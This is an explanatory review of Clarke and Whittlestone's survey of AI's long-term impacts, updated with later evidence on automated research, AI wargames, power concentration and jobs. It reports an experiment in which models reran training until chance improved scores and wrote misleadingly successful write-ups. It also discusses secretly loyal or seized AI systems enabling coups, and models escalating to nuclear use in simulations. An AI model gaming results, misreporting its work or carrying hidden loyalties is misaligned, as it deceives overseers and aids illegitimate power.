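# Clarke and Whittlestone's survey of the potential long-term impacts of AI

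## What the survey asks and how it was made

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) is a nine-page paper on how artificial intelligence could change the world for many generations. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 22 June 2022, and it appeared that August at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in Oxford. The survey is a review of existing arguments rather than a poll. Clarke and Whittlestone gathered reasons other writers had given for expecting AI to have very lasting effects, good or bad, and sorted them into five areas: scientific progress, cooperation and conflict, power and inequality, epistemic processes (how a society produces, spreads and evaluates information and uses it to make decisions), and the values that steer humanity's future. For each area, they also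 list questions for researchers to take up.

Both authors worked on the risks of advanced AI. Clarke had written several posts on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, including an overview of "longtermist" AI governance in January 2022. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a later work by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, traces the history of efforts to keep AI from posing risks on the scale of human extinction. The survey borrows its definitions from longtermist philosophy, but a reader can use it without accepting longtermism, because questions such as whether AI could keep a regime in power for centuries are empirical.

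Whittlestone had already tried to clear up the word "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that researchers on AI and society used "near-term" and "long-term" for several things at once, and they pulled four of these apart:

- capabilities: today's systems, or much more advanced ones
- impacts: immediate effects on society, or effects much further into the future
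- certainty: well-understood problems, or speculative ones
- extremity: effects of any size, or only the very large ones

Each is a matter of degree, and mixing them up leads people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that superhuman AI could threaten humanity by citing survey data showing that experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom had not assumed in his argument that it was close.

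The important distinction for the survey is between when an AI capability arrives and how long its effects last. A biased algorithm already in use might entrench an inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that people who conflated the two would neglect such cases, and they classed most of their own research as work on the medium-to-long-term impacts of near-to-medium-term systems. The survey does not cite their paper, but it makes the same distinction by defining a long-term impact by how long the effect lasts, with no minimum for how advanced the AI must be.

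The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* also argues against the two labels, but it recommends looking only 5 to 15 years ahead. That window is close enough to ground forecasts in current research trends and far enough off that the effects have not yet become entrenched. A survey of effects a century away loses much of that grounding.

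Whittlestone and Clarke also wrote a companion chapter, *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022), which covers much of the same ground for people interested in AI governance. It is the second chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues. Unlike the survey, the chapter has no 100-year horizon. It discusses harms ranging from those already visible, such as facial recognition that performs many times worse on darker faces, to humans losing control of important decisions, and it sorts its material into three kinds of benefit and five kinds of harm. Four of the harms (conflict, concentrated power, damage to collective problem-solving, loss of control) correspond to areas of the survey, while the fifth, society's growing exposure to attacks and accidents, has no area of its own there. The chapter also gives policy advice where the survey leaves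 open questions. For example, Whittlestone and Clarke suggest that governments might prohibit AI in nuclear command and control, and that they should monitor AI progress to get early warning of new capabilities.

### What counts as a long-term impact

Clarke and Whittlestone follow the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill in defining the far future as everything from some time *t* onwards, where *t* is surprisingly long after a decision, "say, 100 years". Here the decision is to develop or deploy some AI technology, so for a system that a company released in 2022, the far future would begin around 2122. The 100 years is only an example, and nothing in the survey depends on the exact figure.

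An effect qualifies in any of four ways. It can make a global catastrophe, an event that seriously damages human well-being worldwide, more or less likely. Clarke and Whittlestone's example is AI enabling the discovery of a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions of people. An effect can also make premature human extinction more or less likely, for which they give no example. It can change the odds of lock-in, where an important feature of the world stays fixed for an extremely long time, as when a robust totalitarian regime holds on to power. Or it can cause some other trajectory change, a persistent change in how good the world is at every later point, such as the end of all disease.

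These kinds overlap, since extinction is also a catastrophe and a regime that lasts ten thousand years is also a persistent change in how good the world is. They work better as criteria for what to include than as a way to divide the subject. Benefits qualify on the same terms as harms, so a tool that makes a pandemic less likely is included. Some events qualify even though their importance for the far future needs further argument. For example, a pathogen could kill hundreds of millions of people and humanity might still recover within the century. Clarke and Whittlestone do not make that further argument themselves but refer the reader to a 2015 blog post by Nick Beckstead.

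Some writers hold that speeding up economic, scientific, legal or moral development would in itself affect the far future. Clarke and Whittlestone set this view aside in a footnote because they find the arguments for it less certain. They give the example of Edison. If he had not invented the light bulb, someone else probably would have soon afterwards, so although he brought the date forward, it is unclear that he made any lasting difference. Acceleration still counts when it affects whether one of the four outcomes occurs. For example, a medical breakthrough that comes before a pandemic instead of after it may prevent a global catastrophe. This qualification matters because most of the survey's material on science concerns acceleration.

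Clarke and Whittlestone expect effects this large because AI could be a general purpose technology. Such technologies are used unusually widely, tend to prompt complementary inventions and have a lot of room for technical improvement. The steam engine and electricity are the standard examples, and both changed societies far more than most inventions do. Clarke (2021), in *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance of shaping AI development*, had distinguished general arguments, which include few details of how AI will develop and what exactly it threatens, from specific ones, which at the extreme describe a complete threat. The argument that AI could be a general purpose technology is near the general end of this range. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, observe that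 people have increasingly seen AI this way since the spread of large language models.

The comparison supports less than the survey needs, though. Steam and electricity had outsized effects, but that does not establish that AI's effects will persist for a century or that they depend on anything people decide now, and the worry about the light bulb applies to electricity as a whole. The survey needs the more specific arguments in the five areas to support those two claims.

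### The method

Clarke and Whittlestone describe their method in a single sentence. They surveyed papers on the societal impacts of AI in general, identified potential impacts of the four kinds, clustered these into areas, and did further research on each area. They therefore drew the five areas from their reading rather than starting with them. For example, they would first survey a paper on facial recognition in policing along with the others. From it, they would keep only the possibility that surveillance helps some regime hold power for a very long time, and they would group that under power and inequality.

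Clarke and Whittlestone do not name any databases, search terms or rules for including a paper, and they do not say how many papers they screened or how many impacts they dropped. They write that they had special trouble finding work on ways AI might bring about a lasting reduction in inequality. Without knowing where they looked, a reader cannot tell whether the gap is in the research or in their search. Clarke and Whittlestone also do not put a probability on any of the impacts.

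Their reference list gives some idea of what they read. The conference paper has 80 references, and a longer version, which Clarke posted on the EA Forum on 18 July 2022, has 81. Seven of the 81 are posts on the EA Forum or the AI Alignment Forum (a discussion site for technical AI safety), another five are blog posts, and about twenty are journal articles. The rest are mostly books, preprints and reports, with a few news pieces and a podcast.

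Only 12 of the 81 sources are posts, but several of the survey's steps from present-day AI to the far future depend on them. These posts include Paul Christiano's scenario of a gradual loss of control, Daniel Kokotajlo's account of AI persuasion tools and Holden Karnofsky's essays on simulated people. The journal articles mostly document what AI can already do or has done, such as predicting protein structures, reading mammograms and mapping the spread of Zika. One exception is a 2017 article in *International Security*, which is part of the basis for the claim that AI could expose hidden nuclear forces to a first strike.

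Reading this way was reasonable because the best overviews Clarke and Whittlestone knew of were a slide deck and two sections of a forum post, so a search limited to journals would probably have missed much of the discussion. The drawback is that these arguments had mostly circulated within one research community. Clarke and Whittlestone thank ten people for comments on a draft, several of whom wrote work that the survey cites.

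### What a systematic review does differently

In a systematic review, researchers publish their databases, search terms and criteria, and report how many documents remained after each stage. The one closest in subject to Clarke and Whittlestone's survey is *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (December 2024), which concerns large-scale threats to entire societies or economies. Three reviewers first tested two search strings in the databases Web of Science, Scopus and MyHein. They kept the string built on fixed phrases such as "catastrophic risk" because it found relevant documents 24.8 percent of the time, against 13.4 percent for a looser one. It returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after duplicates were removed. All three reviewers screened these independently; 112 passed, and a closer check reduced them to 86. The researchers drew 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of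 risk from those 86 documents.

The 13 categories include most of the survey's harms, under headings such as power, information, warfare and control. They also include damage to the environment and harm to animals, for which the survey has no area. A documented search can reveal omissions like these, but it also creates others. The reviewers excluded blogs and websites, which would have ruled out Christiano, Kokotajlo and Karnofsky, and they looked only for risks, so the survey's possible benefits have no counterpart in the review. They also concede that their keywords came from a brief, unstructured look at the literature, and they took no position on whether any of the risks was plausible.

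The review by Luna Carmeno and colleagues is much larger. It follows PRISMA 2020, a reporting standard for systematic reviews, and covers AI's effects on the environment as well as human well-being. They searched Scopus, arXiv and the working papers of the National Bureau of Economic Research up to the end of 2024, and also tracked citations. Out of 6,655 records they kept 1,291 studies, 768 of them on well-being. They screened studies without seeing who wrote them or where they appeared.

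This allowed them to report proportions. Well-being studies split almost evenly, with 44 percent describing AI's effects as mainly positive and 46 percent as mainly negative. Among inequality studies, 57 percent were mainly negative. This lends some support to Clarke and Whittlestone's remark that they found little on the hopeful side, although a study counted as positive here need not describe a lasting effect. Among studies of existential risk, which here includes loss of control and AI-enabled warfare, 65 percent were mainly negative. But 86 percent of the existential-risk studies were conceptual, so the 65 percent figure mostly measures how often scholars argue that the effects are negative and is not the probability of any outcome.

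Their published search terms also let readers find a weakness in the search, a check that nobody could run on the survey. The well-being search in Scopus required a word such as "health", "job", "equality" or "society" near the words for AI and impact, but it had no term for catastrophe, extinction or war. A paper on those subjects could get in only if it happened to use one of the listed words or was found another way, such as through citation tracking.

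Clarke and Whittlestone's method is good enough to show that there are arguments that AI could lead to very long-lasting change by several routes, and how those arguments work. One good argument in a forum post is enough for this purpose, so a search that excludes the post does worse. The survey also makes some claims about the balance of arguments, for which the method is a poor basis. For example, it concludes that there are currently more reasons for concern than for optimism about epistemic processes, but the number of reasons found on each side depends on where one looks.

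### The conference paper and the forum version

The EA Forum version keeps the five areas and adds material in three places. It opens with takeaways that Clarke and Whittlestone do not present as original. They say that advanced AI could be very good or very bad for humanity, and that the outcome is not yet settled. They also say that long-term impacts do not require AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks), since many could come from a collection of more specialised AI services. Finally, they say that there are several pathways to such impacts, and that each could be enough by itself.

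The takeaway about AGI is a plainer version of Prunkl and Whittlestone's 2020 argument that modest systems can have very long-lasting effects. The takeaway about pathways means that refuting one argument does not refute the others. The survey gives no probability for any pathway, so the strength of the overall case remains an open question.

The forum version also discusses digital people, hypothetical computer simulations of people who might be as conscious as we are. Clarke and Whittlestone use them as an example of a scientific advance that could bring enormous benefits or harms. It could lead to a stable world without disease or material poverty, or to one in which a ruler programs the environment so that nobody can ever remove him. In a footnote, they say they expect many readers to be sceptical and call that scepticism "very justified".

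The last addition is a passage on conflict between AI systems, which relies on a research agenda that Jesse Clifton posted on the Alignment Forum. One part of the passage is about the threat that a powerful system might create huge numbers of digital people and make them suffer in order to get its way. Readers who think conscious simulations are impossible can set that part aside. The other part, which does not depend on digital people, is the argument that powerful systems might fight because they cannot credibly commit to a peace settlement, or because each has private information about its chances of winning and a reason to misrepresent it.

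## Its claims about science, cooperation and conflict

Most of the biggest changes in human history go back at least partly to science or technology. Clarke and Whittlestone mention the steam engine, modern medicine, computers and the internet. If AI changes how fast such breakthroughs arrive, it could have very lasting effects too, and *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* lists four ways it could speed them up:

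- AI tools make each scientist more productive. The survey's example is Elicit, a research assistant built on the language model GPT-3, which helps with literature reviews and brainstorming.
- AI takes over work in making consumer goods, which frees more people to become scientists.
- AI raises economic growth, which leaves more money for research.
- AI does a growing share of the research itself, including generating ideas and running experiments.

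Clarke and Whittlestone expect the most dramatic effects from the last of these, because software is easy to copy. A program that can test hypotheses can run as thousands of copies at once, day and night. With the other three, people still do the research, so the number of researchers and the hours they work limit its speed.

Clarke and Whittlestone's main example is AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's 3D shape from its chemical sequence. Biologists had struggled with this problem for years because there were too many hypotheses for people to work through. Clarke and Whittlestone treat each possible setting of the neural network's parameters as one hypothesis, so training the network amounts to testing a huge number of them. They use the example to show that AI might achieve things that were out of reach in practice, as well as things that scientists would have managed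 later anyway. This matters for the far future because the objection about Edison's light bulb doesn't apply to a breakthrough that nobody else would have made. AlphaFold 2 is a weaker example of automated science, though, because it automated one step of the research. People chose the problem, designed the network and collected the known protein structures it learned from.

### Which parts of science AI can automate

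The survey leaves open which capabilities AI would need to automate much of the research in different fields. Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from mathematics and AI research.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it working with Anthropic's model Claude, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Checking it took about a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis,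 and several proof checkers accepted it.

People still did a lot of the work. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. So even within mathematics, the human share ranges from months of an expert's time to almost nothing. Alpöge published no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians may need years to understand the argument, but they could accept it already because Lean had checked it. Few other sciences have a comparable way to check results.

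AI research is harder to check, and models have done less well at carrying out a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better technique for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their results with a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, and 15 percent after correcting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also repeated near-identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, and their write-ups misleadingly implied success. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match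 the human method, so they had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as finding a new one.

Models do much better when somebody else chooses the problem and writes the code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model only designed experiments and interpreted results, while the same second model did the programming every time. The standard for each task was the best attempt by 24 human experts working under the same limits. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

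That efficiency has doubled about every three months among leading models since December 2025. But the quality of the final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, so a model that excels at them might do much worse in a field where an experiment takes two years.

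AI research at Anthropic seems to have sped up a lot with people still in charge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the company and published a report in November 2026. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help.) Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concludes from the report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. But people still set research priorities and decide which results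 to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the same month.

If METR is right, research can double in speed without full automation, so making scientists more productive seems more important than the survey suggested. However, helping scientists has become harder to distinguish from automating part of their research, since an AI agent that runs a scientist's experiments does both.

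Mathematicians and AI researchers also do nearly all their work on computers. The breakthroughs most important to the survey, such as reversing ageing, would need laboratory work and clinical trials as well, which copying software does less to speed up. Success in mathematics is therefore only weak evidence that AI will soon bring about the scientific changes Clarke and Whittlestone describe.

### Benefits, dangers and the pacing problem

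Clarke and Whittlestone give two main examples of far-future benefits. Better ways to generate or store energy could make catastrophic climate change less likely, and an understanding of ageing could improve life from then on. They also mention nearer benefits, including the first clinical trial of an AI-designed drug, in Japan, and the prospect that AlphaFold 2 will help find enzymes that break down industrial waste.

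Some scientific advances are hard to classify as benefits or dangers. Faster progress in cognitive science might make digital people possible, and Clarke and Whittlestone leave open whether a world with them would be better than today's. The answer depends partly on whether a simulation can be conscious and partly on moral questions that experiments can't settle.

The same acceleration also creates dangers. AI might make it easier to build a dangerous pathogen with little expertise and readily available materials. More speculatively, it might lead to atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed technology for assembling objects from very small parts. This could make drones and uranium centrifuges cheaper to produce, or allow someone to release tiny self-replicating machines that consume the earth's resources. Nobody has developed the technology, and Clarke and Whittlestone say it is unclear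 whether anyone can.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested part of the claim about pathogens in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot could turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker in 2025, though the result is also compatible with a modest benefit. Models have improved a lot since then, and the trial cannot show how much newer ones would help. It also did not test how much AI helps trained biologists, who are more likely to be able to make a pathogen.

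Faster science would also worsen the pacing problem, the tendency of law and regulation to fall behind new technology. The survey gives four causes:

- Developers know more about a new technology than the people who regulate it.
- Technology companies often have more resources than governments, and can attract the best people with higher salaries.
- Interest groups lobby to keep subsidies, tax loopholes and other arrangements that benefit them, which makes policy slow to change.
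- Governments need to act before a technology becomes expensive or difficult to control, but at that stage its effects are hard to predict. This is the Collingridge dilemma.

Clarke and Whittlestone draw a historical comparison with a cluster of deaths in late nineteenth-century New York, where power lines had spread without regulation. More money and better staff would help governments with the first two causes, but the Collingridge dilemma would remain. AISI warns that automated AI research could also outpace the ability to measure what new systems can do and to test safety measures. Developers might then not understand the risks either, so regulators could not solve the problem just by learning what companies know.

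The survey concludes that AI could lead to very rapid scientific progress, and that this would probably have long-term impacts, but that it is very unclear whether they would be good or bad. Much depends on which fields speed up most. If AI helps scientists make a broad vaccine five years before it helps anyone make a new pathogen, it reduces the danger, but if the pathogen comes first, millions of people could die. The evidence from 2026 supports the prediction of rapid progress, at least for research on computers, but does little to settle whether protective research will move faster than dangerous research.

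### How AI might help people cooperate

Clarke and Whittlestone rely on Dafoe and colleagues' *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) for ways AI might improve cooperation. Machine translation could help people in different countries find common ground. AI could also help design systems that reward people for sharing information truthfully, or predict which norms and institutions would lead to good behaviour worldwide.

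The most ambitious suggestion is that AI might help parties commit to assurance contracts, which bind each party only if enough others sign. A country that would never give up its nuclear weapons first might sign one, because it would have to disarm only if its rivals did too. AI might provide a precise language for the terms and work out their strategic consequences. The countries would still need a way to verify that nobody had hidden any warheads.

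Clarke and Whittlestone expect more cooperation to improve the far future because conflict harms everyone involved and global problems need joint solutions. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, are less confident that better AI leads to more cooperation. They agree that AI could monitor agreements, mediate or find compromises that people had missed. But anyone who wants an advantage over a rival also has a reason to use AI to get it. They compare this to adults, who can stop children from fighting but still fight each other.

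Hammond and colleagues' report is about what goes wrong when many AI systems interact. It covers agents that share a goal but fail to coordinate, agents with different goals that end up in conflict, and agents that cooperate when they should be competing. To test coordination, they trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian rules. The two sets of rules have drivers pull over to opposite sides for an ambulance. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. On conflict, they cite a test in which groups of language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. The best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time.

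The survey does not discuss unwanted cooperation. After German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28 percent in places with two competing stations, apparently because the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other. This complicates the survey's assumption that more cooperation is better. Two governments could also use AI to cooperate against their own citizens, for example by sharing surveillance data on dissidents.

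### How AI might lead to war

The most obvious danger is new weapons, including autonomous weapons and pathogens engineered through faster progress in biology. Clarke and Whittlestone say they find it hard to describe a plausible way for autonomous weapons to directly cause a global catastrophe, but they think regulating these weapons would be valuable practice for governing more advanced AI.

Automated decisions could also start or widen a war by mistake. At the tactical level, the AI systems of two border patrols might accidentally fire on each other, and their governments might respond by escalating. At the strategic level, a system that predicts conflicts might wrongly warn of an imminent attack. The danger remains even with humans in charge, because automation makes decisions faster and more complex, which leads people to make more mistakes.

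AI could also change governments' incentives to attack. If it can find hidden nuclear launchers, a first strike becomes more attractive. If it makes attacks harder to trace, the attacker risks less. Data centres and military AI systems could become tempting targets, and their owners might feel pressure to use vulnerable systems before losing them. Countries might also fight over chip factories and raw materials.

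Several of these dangers can combine. Suppose a government's warning system mistakes a rival's military exercise for the start of an attack. The leaders have only minutes to respond and cannot find out how the system produced the warning. They also fear that the rival's AI has located their missile launchers, so they might lose the ability to retaliate if they wait. They therefore move the launchers and put them on high alert. The rival's system detects this and correctly warns that the other side is preparing to launch. The rival's leaders must then decide whether to strike first, and they have better evidence of an impending attack than the first government had. A sceptical officer or a phone call could end the crisis at any point if there is enough time.

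Humans make every decision in this example. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*), but a leader could keep that promise and still act on bad advice from an AI system.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test what language models recommend or do in a crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early wargame in which models controlled eight simulated countries during a 14-day crisis. All the models were prone to sudden escalation.

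In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied newer models in more detail. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised action, and the opponent could not tell when this happened. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

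| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages for all-out war come from three cases, two of which were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the simulation raised both to the maximum. An accident is much more dangerous when both sides are already near the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

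The game may exaggerate how aggressive the models would be in other settings. Every match had a winner, which gave the models a reason to treat the crisis as a contest, and no humans played for comparison. The scenario also mattered, as GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline but in all of its games with one.

Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use when they asked models for single recommendations. They put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varying the country and the wording and repeating every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and to use them in under 2 percent. The two studies disagree less than their figures make it seem, because these are rates per answer, while Payne's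 are rates per game, and each game gave a model many chances to escalate.

The inconsistency of the answers is more worrying for a government that wants advice, because a leader who asks only once would have no way of knowing about it. The answers matched across all five repetitions on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

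### Threats and failed bargains between AI systems

Private information could cause the kind of fight between AI systems that the forum version describes, even when both would be better off with a deal. Suppose two systems dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. If both know that each has an even chance of winning, each expects to get 30 from fighting (half of 100, minus 20), so both would prefer any split that gives each side more than 30. But if each has private information that makes it think it has an 80 percent chance, each expects 60 from fighting, and no split of 100 can give both sides 60. They could compare their information, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal.

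A deal can also fail when neither side hides anything. If one system expects to be much stronger next year, it cannot easily convince the other that it won't demand more then. The other system may decide to fight now, while it still has a chance.

AI systems might be better than humans at solving these problems. If others can inspect how a system makes decisions, it can prove that it's telling the truth or will keep a promise. However, the same openness could prove that it will carry out a threat, and threats are more tempting when the victim is sure to believe them. Hammond and colleagues also discuss both uses of commitment, and note that many of the results on its possible benefits are still theoretical. They add that making each AI system faithful to its owner would not prevent conflict between owners who want different things. Their report is not fully independent support for the survey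 here, because its authors include Jesse Clifton, whose research agenda is the source of the forum version's argument.

### Whether conflict will gain more than cooperation

Clarke and Whittlestone conclude that AI currently seems more likely to have bad than good long-term effects in this area. They base this on their view that capabilities that make conflict more likely or more severe get more focus and investment than those that help people cooperate, but they cite no figures or sources for that view.

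The survey's verdict is still plausible. According to Hammond and colleagues, by 2025 Palantir had built military planning tools based on language models, while methods for teaching AI agents to reward each other for cooperating still worked only in fairly simple simulations. This suggests that military uses were closer to deployment, but it does not show how much anyone spent on either. The spending would also be hard to classify. Companies develop machine translation to sell it, yet the survey lists it as a tool for cooperation, and a better warning system could prevent a war or start one. Even good figures would only partly support the verdict, since a cheap tool that helped two nuclear powers trust each other could matter more than a large weapons programme.

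## Its claims about power, public knowledge and control of the future

A country or company with better AI can gain a lot of power without fighting anyone. Clarke and Whittlestone think AI will probably shift wealth and political power towards those with access to the best systems. They are unsure whether the world will end up more equal or less equal, and how long the change will last.

The hopeful argument is that if AI makes economies grow faster, poverty may fall, as it has tended to in developing countries that grew. But the incomes of the rich could grow faster than those of the poor, so inequality may not fall even if poverty does. Clarke and Whittlestone also mention early ideas for using AI to reduce inequality directly, such as simulating how a society would respond to a change, or keeping software from discriminating when it chooses who sees a job advertisement. They say they found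 very little on how any reduction in inequality could last.

AI might also help weaker workers catch up. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, the US central banker Michael Barr (2026) describes an experiment in which professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first alone and then with AI. With AI they took 40 percent less time on average, and the quality rose by 18 percent. Those who had done worst alone improved most. This narrows the gap between workers but not the gap between workers and company owners, and it helps only while employers still need the workers.

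Clarke and Whittlestone found more to say on the other side, and describe four worrying trends:

- Companies with more data, computing power and talent build better products, win more customers and can then afford more data, computing power and talent. AI industries may therefore tend towards monopoly, and rich countries may pull further ahead of poor ones.
- The harms and benefits fall unequally. AI systems already discriminate against marginalised groups, who are also less likely to benefit from advances such as personalised healthcare.
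- Automation could put many people out of work and push down wages in the remaining jobs, because more people would compete for them.
- Companies and governments are gaining more control over people's lives. China has used facial recognition to watch Uighurs, and language models could become tools of political persuasion.

These trends could reinforce each other. Suppose one company automates most of a country's office work and spends the profits on data centres, so its rivals fall further behind. The workers it replaced can no longer strike, and they can't afford the best AI tools. When they campaign for a tax to compensate them, the company lobbies against it with persuasion software they can't match. The government now gets most of its revenue from the company, so it has little reason to take the workers' side. The resulting inequality could last even after the company loses its technical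 lead.

### Gaining power and keeping it

At the extreme, a small group could come to control the rest of the world. This might happen suddenly, if the group built AI so much more powerful than anyone else's that the group gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. Clarke and Whittlestone compare this to the Spanish conquistadors, who took over large parts of America partly because of better technology and strategy. Epidemics and local allies also helped the conquistadors, so it is hard to tell from their case how much a technological lead alone would achieve.

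Power could also shift gradually, without anyone seizing it. As machines do more of the work, the share of national income that goes to workers instead of owners might fall towards zero. Most people would then be unable to earn a living, and the few who owned the AI systems and other capital would control the future. The historical comparison is the spread of Western values such as individualism and trust in abstract rules, which came to dominate much of the world because societies that held them were more successful economically and militarily.

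Neither route is enough for a long-term impact, since regimes that gain power usually lose it. AI might also help them keep it. A regime could use surveillance to find and suppress its opponents, or build its aims into the AI systems that run society. Those systems could keep pursuing its aims for a very long time, whereas human successors tend to change a founder's plans.

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, include keeping power in their definition. AI must help a few people acquire power, they must use it to disempower most of humanity, and the result must become impossible to meaningfully contest or reverse. Stead and Hobbs give two reasons AI might make this possible. Heads of state have always needed generals and officials who could turn against them, and loyal AI systems could replace those people. Ordinary people have had some influence because rulers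 needed their work, taxes and military service, and automation could remove each of these needs.

Stead and Hobbs add a faster route to power than the survey's sudden takeover. Somebody could hack powerful AI systems, give them hidden loyalties or seize them by force. In the survey's scenario, a group develops the most powerful AI itself, whereas someone who took control this way would need no technological lead.

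Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how such a seizure could lead to a coup. A military might train its AI systems to obey a particular official instead of the law, or a company might make its models secretly loyal to its leaders. Until now, large projects have needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 at its peak. A small group with enough AI workers could carry out a project of that size without convincing anyone else that it was a good idea.

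Hadshar also gives reasons to doubt that power will become extremely concentrated. No country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1 percent, so no one is close to controlling most of the world. Competitors might keep up with the leading developer. Nearly everybody, including most powerful people, would lose from extreme concentration and so has a reason to resist it. Someone planning a coup might also worry that the AI would turn on them.

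Stead and Hobbs thank both Hadshar and Whittlestone for comments, so the agreement between these accounts and the survey is weaker evidence than if the authors had worked separately.

### Evidence on jobs and AI companies

So far AI has affected who gets hired more than how many people work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of job losses across the economy. However, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. More experienced workers had no comparable gap. Companies mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them, and the declines were mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks.

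It isn't certain that AI caused this. Some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap shrinks when the researchers control for education. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new US graduates in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Both results could be right, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer may find work in a less exposed occupation.

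The fall in labour's share of US income looks more like the gradual scenario. The share fell to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, after staying between about 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). But the decline started long before companies used much AI, and Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports one economist's view that recent productivity gains also predate AI. Even if the share kept falling as fast as it has since 2000, it would take roughly a century or more to reach zero, so the scenario depends on AI greatly speeding up the decline.

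The evidence on monopoly differs across parts of the industry. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the score for language model services at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent, but the four largest companies still had 81 percent.

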